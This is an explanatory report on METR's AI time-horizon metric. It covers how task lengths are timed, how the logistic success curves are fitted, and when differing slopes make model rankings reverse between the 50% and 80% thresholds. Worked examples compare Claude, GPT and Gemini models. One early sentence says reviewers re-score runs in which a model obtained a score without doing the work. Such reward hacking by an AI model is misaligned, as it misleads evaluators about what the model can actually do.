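# Comparing AI models by one task-length threshold when their success curves have different slopes

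## What a task-length threshold measures and how it is computed

The time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can finish, where length is the time skilled people take to do them. A model attempts a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a second to more than a day of human work. It typically does well on the short tasks and badly on the long ones, and its 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its first time-horizon measurements in March 2025, building on a suggestion the researcher Richard Ngo had made two years earlier, and has kept adding models since.

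Two models can have the same horizon but different success rates at other task lengths. Suppose models A and B both have a 50% horizon of two hours. A completes 96% of 15-minute tasks and 4% of 16-hour tasks, while B completes 74% and 26%. A is the better choice for 15-minute tasks. B is better for someone who wants a 16-hour task done and can easily discard failed attempts, because it is about six times as likely to succeed. The models differ in the slope of their success curves, meaning how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The calculation that gives the horizon also gives the slope.

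### Timing people

The procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) begins with timing people on tasks. For the longer tasks, these were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, METR's David Rein explained that researchers would learn little from timing random passers-by, because they don't do this work. Unlike a real employee, the people timed aren't familiar with the project, so two hours of human time means two hours for a competent freelancer or new hire.

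When several people finish a task, its human time t is the geometric mean of their times, found by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three people need 30, 60 and 240 minutes, t is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 240, or about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. The geometric mean suits data in which people differ by ratios, and it limits how much one slow worker can raise the result. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, put the ordinary averages about 25% higher than the geometric means.

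The mean includes only successful attempts, and just 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because contractors often gave up for reasons that had little to do with the task, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded moving on. They accept that this probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are. The values of t are therefore noisy, and 21 of them are researchers' estimates because there were no usable times for those tasks.

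Exam designers usually rank questions by how few people can answer them. On AXRP, Rein justified using time instead by pointing out that models already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, yet fail at ordinary chores with many steps. He suggested, cautiously, that timing only people with the relevant expertise removes some of the effect of expertise from the measure, leaving something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

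On this scale, picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes when the rules are shown only through examples. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

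### Running and scoring the models

METR then has each model attempt every task several times through a scaffold, a program that gives the model its tools and manages its interaction with the computer. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current figures, reports six.

Every run is scored as a pass or a fail. Many tasks allow only those two outcomes. For tasks with a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark that represents human performance, usually the target that the human workers were trying to reach. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the work, and re-score them. Some tasks are closely related, such as a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword, and a model that can do one can probably do the other. Before the fitting, the researchers therefore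 group tasks into families and weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine crosswords together count as three tasks.

### Fitting the curve

The data for one model are passes and fails at many values of t. METR fits a smooth curve to them, and two changes of scale turn that curve into a straight line.

The first step replaces probability with log-odds. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, 80% gives odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39, and 20% gives odds of 1/4 and log-odds of −1.39. Unlike probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they can follow a straight line.

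The second replaces human time with its natural logarithm, so equal ratios of time become equal steps. Going from 15 to 30 minutes is the same step as going from four hours to eight, because each doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.693.

The fit assumes that log-odds fall in a straight line as log time rises:

ln(p/(1−p)) = β · (ln h − ln t)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h the right-hand side is zero, the odds are even, and p is 50%. Each extra unit of ln t, which means a task about 2.7 times as long, takes β off the log-odds. Solving for p gives the success curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians know as a logistic:

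p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Running the formula backwards gives the human time at which the curve crosses any other success rate q, the q-horizon:

t_q = h · ((1−q)/q)^(1/β)

For q = 80%, the fraction (1−q)/q is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β). Models A and B have the same 50% horizon, h = 2 hours, but their slopes β are 1.5 and 0.5. Their 80% horizons are therefore about 48 minutes for A and 7.5 minutes for B.

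As a worked example, suppose a model passes six of eight runs on a 30-minute task and two of eight on a four-hour task.

1. The odds are 6/2 = 3 on the short task and 2/6 = 1/3 on the long one. The log-odds are 1.10 and −1.10.
2. The logarithms of the times in minutes are ln 30 = 3.40 and ln 240 = 5.48.
3. Log-odds fall by 2.20 while log time rises by 2.08, so β = 2.20/2.08 ≈ 1.06.
4. The line crosses zero halfway between the two tasks, at a log time of 4.44. That is about 85 minutes, the 50% horizon.
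5. The 80% horizon is 85 · 4^(−1/1.06), or about 23 minutes.
6. For a two-hour task the curve gives p = 1/(1 + (120/85)^1.06), or about 41%.

Neither task in the example is as short as 23 minutes. The 80% horizon comes from carrying the line on past the data.

With a hundred or more tasks, no line passes through every point, and a task that the model always passes has infinite log-odds, so it can't be plotted. Logistic regression avoids both problems by finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails, taken together, most probable. Kwa and colleagues fit each model separately, so each has its own slope and horizon. To see how much the results depend on the particular tasks and runs, they resample the data with repeats allowed, first task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and refit the curve each time. The spread over 10,000 samples gives the error bars.

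The value of β depends on the base of logarithm used in the fit, although the horizon does not, and METR's formula just has "log" without specifying the base. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average β on the original tasks as roughly 0.6, which is a slope per doubling of human time. Dividing it by ln 2 gives about 0.87, the value to use in the formulas above. The size of the 80% horizons confirms the unit. Kwa and colleagues found them roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons, and 4^(1/0.87) is 4.9, whereas using 0.6 without converting it would give a factor of ten.

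### What a 50% horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty by the time a person would need. It does not mean that the model can work for two hours, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining short tasks does not make a long one. Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work is easily split among many workers.

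The 50% describes tasks of that length as a group, and the success rate on any one of them can be very different. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most two-hour tasks, GPT-5 is either very likely to succeed or very likely to fail, but the user doesn't know which beforehand.

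The number also depends on the kind of work and on whose completion time is used for t. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. When Kwa and colleagues tested a handful of real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

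### Why 50%, and the link to item response theory

One reason to use 50% is that small errors in the success rate move the threshold much less near the middle of the curve than near the top. With β = 1, a drop from 50% to 49% shifts the matching task length by about 4%, a drop from 80% to 79% shifts it by about 6%, and a drop from 99% to 98% doubles it. A few broken tasks could therefore greatly distort a 99% horizon while barely changing the 50% horizon. METR adds that a 99% measurement would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. The choice of threshold made little difference for METR's original purpose of finding the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204.

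The 50% mark also has a precedent in item response theory, the branch of psychometrics behind many standardised tests. The theory places each person's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale and uses a logistic curve to convert the difference between them into the probability of a correct answer. That probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Replacing ability with ln h and difficulty with ln t gives METR's formula.

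Item response theory and METR's method measure difficulty differently. Item response theory estimates it from the answers, so a question is hard if few people get it right, and especially if strong people get it wrong. METR sets a task's difficulty before any model attempts it, using the time the task takes people. This gives a scale in hours, which anyone can understand, but it assumes that what takes people longer is harder for models, and harder at a steady rate. A scale estimated from answers doesn't need that assumption, but its units mean nothing outside the test. METR's fit also gives each model its own slope, whereas the common two-parameter version of item response theory gives each question a slope, which expresses how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) combines the two approaches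 by recomputing METR's horizons with difficulties that the models' own results help to determine.

### The task suites and the current trend

METR has changed its task suite twice, and a horizon is always specific to the suite used to measure it. The first suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks: 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from the HCAST collection that take 1 minute to 30 hours, and seven eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53.

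| | TH1.0 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using TH1.0 results for the oldest models |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When the tasks changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty. Horizons from different suites therefore shouldn't be ranked together. The date of a figure also matters, because in March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its published figures.

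Adding more long tasks narrowed the error bars, but they are still wide. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the TH1.1 estimate was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure, and METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR introduced the third suite, TH2, in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article reports a doubling every four months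 for the original plot. This is close to the TH1.1 rate since 2023, but the original paper gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Some of the new tasks are also hard to score as pass or fail, which the curve requires. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who judged the designs found none of them useful.

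## Finding out whether one threshold can rank two models

People mostly use time horizons to compare models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page lists METR's 50% horizons and describes them as the longest task that a model can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is twice the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A ratio like this holds at every success rate only if the two models have the same slope. Otherwise, the ratio changes with the success rate, and at some rate the order flips. That rate can be calculated from the two models' horizons and slopes.

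### The ratio at other success rates

Taking logarithms of the q-horizon formula, t_q = h · ((1−q)/q)^(1/β), gives

ln t_q = ln h + (1/β) · ln((1−q)/q)

Writing this for models A and B and subtracting one from the other gives the logarithm of the ratio of their q-horizons:

ln(t_q,A / t_q,B) = ln(h_A/h_B) + ln((1−q)/q) · (1/β_A − 1/β_B)

The first term on the right is the gap at 50%. The second corrects that gap for any other success rate q. The correction is zero at q = 50%, because ln 1 = 0, and grows in magnitude as q moves away from 50%. For example, ln((1−q)/q) is −1.39 at 80%, −2.20 at 90% and −4.60 at 99%.

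When the slopes are equal, the bracket is zero and so is the correction. Suppose A and B have 50% horizons of four hours and one hour, and both have a slope of 0.87, the average on METR's original tasks. Their 80% horizons are about 49 and 12 minutes, and their 99% horizons are about 73 and 18 seconds. A's horizon is four times B's at every threshold, so one threshold is enough to compare them.

When the slopes differ, the ratio depends on q. The bracket contains 1/β, the distance in log time over which a model's log-odds fall by one. A flatter curve has a larger 1/β, so its q-horizon shrinks faster as the required success rate rises.

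### Where two curves cross

In log-odds against log time, each success curve is a straight line, and two straight lines with different slopes meet exactly once. At that point the two q-horizons are equal and the log ratio is zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for q gives the log-odds at the crossing point:

ln(q*/(1−q*)) = ln(h_A/h_B) / (1/β_A − 1/β_B)

The task length at the crossing point comes from setting the two lines equal, β_A(ln h_A − ln t) = β_B(ln h_B − ln t), and solving for t:

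ln t* = (β_A · ln h_A − β_B · ln h_B) / (β_A − β_B)

The model with the steeper curve succeeds more often on tasks shorter than t*, and the model with the flatter curve succeeds more often on longer ones. The two imaginary models at the start of the report have slopes of 1.5 and 0.5 and the same two-hour horizon, so their curves cross at two hours, where both models succeed 50% of the time. This is why the first was better at 15-minute tasks and the second at 16-hour ones.

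If the model that leads at 50% success has the flatter curve, the two curves cross above 50%, at a shorter task length, and a stricter threshold may reverse the ranking. If the leader has the steeper curve, they cross below 50%, at a longer task length, and the leader stays ahead at every stricter threshold.

The slopes need not be published. Since the 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β), a model's two published horizons give

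β = ln 4 / ln(h / t_80%)

Each model's task lengths at 50% and 80% success are enough to locate where the two curves cross. They also allow a check without calculation, because logistic curves cross at most once, so a model that leads at both 50% and 80% leads at every rate in between.

### Claude Opus 4.5 against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long coding jobs. On TH1.0, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the highest METR had measured. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that Opus 4.5 excels mainly on longer tasks.

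METR has published two figures for the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its evaluation report on the model gives 162 minutes, while its TH1.1 release (METR, 2026) lists the model's TH1.0 result as 173 minutes. The second figure is better for this comparison because the release lists it alongside the 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. Wikipedia's *METR* also gives 173 minutes, along with an 80% horizon of 32 minutes.

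The slopes follow from those numbers. For Opus 4.5, β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, β = ln 4 / ln(173/32) ≈ 0.82. At the crossing point the log-odds are

ln(289/173) / (1/0.58 − 1/0.82) ≈ 0.513/0.493 ≈ 1.04

where the last two steps use unrounded slopes. Log-odds of 1.04 mean a success rate of 74%, and both curves reach it at a human time of 49 minutes. (Starting from 162 minutes instead moves the crossing to 75% and 46 minutes.) The ratio formula fills in the rest:

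| Success rate | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 min | 173 min | 1.67 |
| 60% | 144 min | 106 min | 1.37 |
| 70% | 68 min | 62 min | 1.10 |
| 80% | 27 min | 32 min | 0.84 |
| 90% | 6.7 min | 12 min | 0.57 |

Opus 4.5 has a 67% longer horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 50%, but a 43% shorter one at 90%. The reversal is less dramatic in success rates. On 15-minute tasks, the curves give 85% for Opus 4.5 and 88% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and on eight-hour tasks they give 43% and 30%. Near the top of a flat curve, a few points of success correspond to a large change in task length, so comparing horizons there exaggerates small differences in performance.

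The reversal at 80% disappeared when the tasks changed. On TH1.1, Wikipedia's table lists Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes for 50% success and 42 minutes for 80%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 237 and 41. The slopes are closer together, about 0.68 and 0.79, and the curves cross at a higher success rate, roughly 82%, on tasks of about 35 minutes. Opus 4.5 is now ahead at both published thresholds, but its lead at 80% is only one minute, and the figures are rounded to the minute.

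In March 2026, METR corrected its fit by removing a penalty on β² that, according to its research note, had made every curve somewhat too shallow. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. The TH1.1 figures just given seem to predate the correction, since 320 minutes is the value METR published for Opus 4.5 in January. A correction like this could reverse a one-minute lead, so these two models are best treated as tied at 80%.

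Opus 4.5 is clearly ahead when the fit has no slope parameter. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) used isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. This method has no β to penalise, so METR's mistake can't have affected the result. Opus 4.5's time horizon is 3.7 hours at 50%, compared with 1.9 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 1.5 hours at 80%, compared with 52.5 minutes. The isotonic curves also predicted held-out results a little better than logistic ones did. The evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was better at the 80% level is weak, because it comes from one suite and depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

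Rankings can still reverse between thresholds without the logistic curve. In Gulyas's results, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are nearly level at 50%, with horizons of 1.0 hours and 57.8 minutes, but at 80% their horizons are 6.1 and 21.7 minutes. Curves of free shape can also cross several times, so finding the same ranking at two thresholds no longer guarantees that it holds at every threshold between them.

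METR's later logistic results include a clearer reversal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which METR added in April 2026 after the correction, has a 50% horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes. The corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are 11 hours 59 minutes and 1 hour 10 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is therefore about twice as long at 50% but more than a fifth shorter at 80%. The slopes are about 0.60 for Opus 4.6 and 1.02 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the curves cross at 74% success on tasks of a little over two hours. On half-hour tasks, the fitted success rates are 87% for Opus 4.6 and 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on eight-hour tasks they are 56% and 42%. If the difference in slope is real and not an accident of which tasks are in the suite, someone choosing between the two for short jobs by the 50% horizon alone would pick the worse model.

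### When the gap is too wide for slopes to matter

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds on TH1.1. Its slope is about 0.80, compared with 0.60 for Opus 4.6. The difference is nearly as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on TH1.0. The newer model again has the flatter curve, so GPT-4's curve must be higher than Opus 4.6's at some task lengths.

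The two models' success curves cross at log-odds of about 12.4, a success rate of 99.9996%, where the task length is about 36 millionths of a second of human work. No such tasks exist, and no test could distinguish one failure in 250,000 from none. For the models' order to reverse at the 80% threshold, Opus 4.6 would need a slope of about 0.20, a third of its fitted value.

The ratio formula turns this into a general test. Model A's lead at 50% holds at success rate q as long as

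ln(h_A/h_B) > |ln((1−q)/q)| · |1/β_A − 1/β_B|

METR has TH1.1 results for about a dozen models released between February 2025 and March 2026. The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon ranges from about 4, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, to about 10, for Opus 4.6. Two models whose slopes differ by that much can rank in the opposite order at 80% from their order at 50% only if their 50% horizons are within a factor of about 2.6 of each other. The factor rises to 4.7 for a reversal at 90% and, if the logistic curve can be trusted that far up, to 25 at 99%.

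We can compare these factors with the pace of progress. At the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days, the leading horizon grows 2.6-fold in about six months. So at the 80% level, we can usually ignore slopes when comparing a leading model with one from a year earlier. Slopes matter when comparing models released within a few months of each other, as a buyer is likely to do.

### Conditions for using one threshold

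If two models' curves are parallel, any threshold ranks the models correctly, and the 50% horizon is the sensible choice because it is the easiest to measure. METR's usual fit lets slopes differ, so we have to either check that the curves are parallel or assume it. The assumption has some support. METR reports in a research note that a shared-slope fit predicted held-out tasks better than any alternative it tried, including separate slopes, which suggests that some of the fitted differences in slope are noise. But a shared-slope fit makes every pair of curves parallel by construction, so getting the same ranking at every threshold is not evidence that reversals don't happen.

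When the curves aren't parallel, one threshold can still rank two models if the curves cross outside the range of task lengths the user cares about. OpenAI's o3 leads Claude Opus 4 at 50% on TH1.1, by 121 minutes to 101, and has the steeper curve. Given the rounding in the published figures, the curves cross somewhere between 10% and 25% success, on tasks of about eight hours or more. A user with shorter tasks can ignore the crossing. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be ranked across all task lengths because their curves cross at two hours, but Opus 4.6 is ahead for someone whose tasks all take five hours or more.

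A very large gap in h, such as the one between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, has the same effect. Rough estimates of the slopes are enough in this case, and they are often the only ones available.

One threshold is also enough to rank two models with different slopes when the decision depends on a fixed success rate. Suppose a company will delegate a type of task to a model only if the model succeeds at least 80% of the time, and it wants to know how long those tasks can be. The 80% horizon gives that length, and the 50% horizon does not. The model with the longer 80% horizon is therefore the better choice for this company, whatever the rest of the curves look like.

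Many decisions start from a task length instead. A team with a backlog of 20-minute bug fixes can find which model will fix more of them by comparing the heights of the two curves at 20 minutes. If the curves cross, the better model depends on whether 20 minutes is above or below t*. If a workload has task lengths on both sides of t*, the comparison requires averaging each curve over the whole workload.

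### Why a correct ranking doesn't make the ratio correct

Showing that A is ahead of B at every rate that matters is a weaker result than showing that A is twice as good. Lee's comparison of Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 is a convenient example. Before the correction, METR put Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, while GPT-5.2 stood at 6 hours 34 minutes and 55 minutes. Opus 4.6 is ahead at both thresholds, by a factor of 2.2 at 50% and 1.15 at 80%. "Twice as long" is a fair description of the 50% horizons and a poor one of the 80% horizons. (The 50% figure is also very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.)

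Even for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, whose order is clear, the ratio between their task lengths depends on the success rate used. It is about 205 at 50% success and 114 at 80%.

If two models' success curves are parallel, the ratio of their horizons is the same at every success threshold. If A's horizon is four times B's, A does as well on four-hour tasks as B does on one-hour tasks, and as well on 40-minute tasks as B does on 10-minute ones. But this still isn't a ratio of capability. With a shared slope of 0.87, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2^0.87, or about 1.8, which raises a 50% success rate to 65% and a 90% rate to 94%. Whether that counts as "twice as capable" depends on what the phrase means, but most people would probably say it doesn't.

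Equal ratios between horizons need not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian, who recomputed METR's horizons, estimate that tasks across much of the range from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, so raising the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 takes less improvement than raising it tenfold from 30 minutes to five hours. This problem exists even when all the curves have the same shape and none cross.

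Epoch AI describes the horizon as the longest task that a model can complete. This would avoid the difficulty only if models passed every task up to some length and failed every longer one. Each model's slope would then be infinite and its 1/β zero, so its horizon would be the same at every threshold. Real success curves are far from this. Opus 4.6 has a twelve-hour horizon but, on its fitted curve, fails about one in eight half-hour tasks.

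### The same problem in drug testing and in exams

Pharmacologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A bioassay measures the strength of a substance by its effect on living things, for example by comparing a new batch of insulin with a standard preparation. The experimenter gives several doses of each and plots the response against the logarithm of the dose. If each animal either responds or doesn't, the plot can use the log-odds of a response, and the dose at which half the animals respond corresponds to the 50% horizon.

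People want to know the relative potency, such as "one milligram of the new batch has the same effect as two milligrams of the standard". It is a single number only if the two dose-response curves are parallel. The horizontal distance between them is then the same at every level of response, and the antilogarithm of that distance is the potency. If the curves aren't parallel, a dose of the new batch might match twice as much of the standard at a 50% response but only 1.2 times as much at 80%. There is then no single potency to report, so analysts check for parallelism first.

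If the new batch contains the same active ingredient at a different concentration, it should behave like a diluted or concentrated version of the standard, so its curve should be a shifted copy of the standard's. Lines that clearly aren't parallel suggest that the two preparations differ in more than strength. Similarly, if two models' success curves are shifted copies of each other, one model may have more of the same ability. If the slopes differ, a single quantity can't describe how the models differ.

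The counterpart in human testing is the one-slope form of item response theory, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. In it, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Subtracting one person's log-odds from another's cancels the difficulty, so the gap is the same on every question and the same person is always ahead. METR's curve with a shared slope has this form. The difference in log-odds between models A and B is β · ln(h_A/h_B), which doesn't depend on the task length t. Nguyen and Fithian therefore call the model scores from shared-slope fits "Rasch abilities".

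In the two-parameter version, the slope is a property of the question. Suppose two questions have the same difficulty, zero, and slopes of 2 and 0.5. A person of ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering the steep question correctly and a 62% chance on the flat one. A person of ability −1 has chances of 12% and 38%. The steep question is easier than the flat one for the stronger person and harder for the weaker person, but the stronger person does better on both. A higher ability always means a better chance on every question, whatever the slopes.

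METR attaches the slope to the model under test, which corresponds to the person, and this reverses the pattern. Tasks now keep the same order of difficulty for every model, since longer tasks are always harder, but the order of the models can change with task length. Two models' success curves can cross only because of this choice. METR's research note lists attaching the slopes to tasks instead as a reasonable alternative that METR had not yet tried. In such a fit, one ability score would rank the models in the same order on every task, and only the size of the gaps between them would vary.

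## Checking whether a difference in slope is real

A separate-slope fit almost always returns different slopes, even for two models that behave alike. The reversal between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on fitted slopes of 0.60 and 1.02, and before relying on a gap like this, we need to know what else could have produced it. Alexander Barry examined this in a March 2026 research note for METR by refitting the TH1.1 data under different assumptions. Most of his examples concern Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. That horizon was so close to the upper end of the task suite that the model's curve depended more on the fit's assumptions than other models' curves did.

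### Which results set the slope

For each task i, let S_i be the model's observed success rate, p_i the fitted probability and w_i the task's weight. The best-fitting h and β are the values that satisfy two equations:

Σ w_i · (S_i − p_i) = 0

Σ w_i · ln t_i · (S_i − p_i) = 0

The first condition requires the curve to predict the right total number of successes. The second requires it to predict the right total when each success is weighted by the log of the task's length, so it depends on how the successes divide between short and long tasks. A surprising result on one of the shortest or longest tasks has the most effect on this weighted total, and therefore on the slope.

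Fixing β in advance leaves only the first equation, so the horizon depends on the model's total score and not on which tasks it passed. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* estimated horizons from overall accuracy alone, with a constant slope parameter of 0.7, and still recovered METR's exponential trend. Fitting a separate slope for each model therefore adds only the information in the second equation, which depends largely on the shortest and longest tasks.

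### Failures on very easy tasks

A logistic curve predicts near-certain success for a capable model on very short tasks, but models do occasionally fail them, and these failures have a large effect on the fit. Suppose a model passes nine of ten runs on easy tasks. The log-likelihood of those results is −6.9 if the curve gives each run a 99.9% chance of success, and −3.3 if it gives each run 90%. By comparison, predicting 60% for a task that the model passes half the time lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.02 per run. Lowering the prediction for the ten easy runs to 90% therefore improves the fit as much as removing a ten-point error from about 180 runs in the middle of the curve. Flattening the whole curve lowers that prediction with the least loss of fit elsewhere.

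Barry measured the effect by counting every Opus 4.6 run on a task under 15 minutes as a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon rose from 1 hour 10 minutes to over 2 hours. These figures imply the slope rose from 0.60 to a little over 0.9.

The two horizons moved in opposite directions because a fitted line pivots around the region where the data are. Most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 attempted are shorter than its 50% horizon. Steepening the line raises it over the short tasks and lowers it over the long ones, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* had already suggested that a version of Claude that passed the 15-second tasks would get a shorter 50% horizon. Barry found a substantial drop only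 for Opus 4.6, the model nearest the edge of the suite.

One remedy is to build a small failure rate into the curve. Barry tried multiplying every predicted probability by 0.995, inspired by research in which people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Judging by the note's later figures, this changed Opus 4.6's thresholds only modestly, to about 11 hours at 50% success and 77 minutes at 80%.

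### The penalty that METR removed

Before the correction of March 2026, METR's fit maximised

10 · (log-likelihood) − β²

The second term is a standard regularisation penalty. It pulls β towards zero, the value at which task length makes no difference to success, though nobody had a reason to expect slopes near zero. METR kept the formula for convenience but replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

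The effect on the 50% horizon depended on the model, again because of the pivot. Barry found that the penalty tended to shorten the horizons of weak models, whose results lie mostly on tasks longer than their horizon, and to lengthen those of strong ones. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures before and after the correction imply slopes of 0.53 and 0.60. Slopes from before March 2026 are likely to be too low, by amounts that vary between models.

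### Too few long tasks, and a few with great influence

No task in TH1.1 takes people more than 30 hours, and the shortest takes one second. In log time, the suite extends 10.7 units below a 12-hour horizon and only 0.9 units above it. The right-hand side of Opus 4.6's curve is therefore mostly extrapolated from the left. Lee adds that the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper bound.

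The few long tasks can also affect the short-task end of the curve. METR (2026) notes, as a limitation of the measure, that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves at tasks near its 20% horizon. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and because it has a single slope, it then predicts more failures on short tasks, even though the model's performance on them hasn't changed.

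In TH1.0, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay for most of 2025. *How to game the METR plot* uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how so few tasks can affect a fitted curve. The model passed about 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours but none on tasks of two to four hours, and its fitted 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The two-to-four-hour group contained six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic was cautious about training the model on cybersecurity. If so, part of the drop in the model's curve reflects subject matter but would look like an effect of length.

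Barry found similar sensitivity in the newer suite by leaving out the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few research problems from RE-Bench accounted for almost all of the difference. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its runs, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry regards the successes as legitimate because the model is unusually good at this sort of optimisation work. The 80% horizon also fell, to about 51 minutes, so the slope changed much less than the horizon, from 0.60 to roughly 0.65 on the private tasks alone.

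### Noise in the human times

METR's fit treats each task's human time as exact. Barry estimated the error in measured times from how much people disagreed on tasks that several of them had completed, assuming that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by random noise. For the lengths that researchers had estimated, Barry compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging three successful timings narrows the 80% range to a factor of about 1.8.

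This noise flattens the measured slope. If a model passes every task under two hours and fails every longer one, its true curve drops straight from 100% to 0% at two hours. But if METR records some three-hour tasks as one-hour tasks and vice versa, the model will seem to fail a few short tasks and pass a few long ones, so its measured curve will slope gently.

For an ordinary straight-line regression, the size of the effect has a simple formula:

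fitted slope = true slope · V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance of the true log times and N is the variance of the noise. The formula is only approximate for a logistic curve, but it shows roughly how large the effect is. Tasks spread evenly in log time between one minute and 30 hours have V ≈ 4.7. Barry's estimates imply N ≈ 1.1 for a task whose length a researcher guessed and N ≈ 0.2 for one that three people completed. The slope would shrink by about 19% in the first case and 4% in the second.

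An old model's success curve falls among shorter tasks, most of which have measured times, while a new model's falls among the longest tasks, few of which do. Even if the two models' true curves had the same slope, noise in the task times would probably make the new model's curve look flatter.

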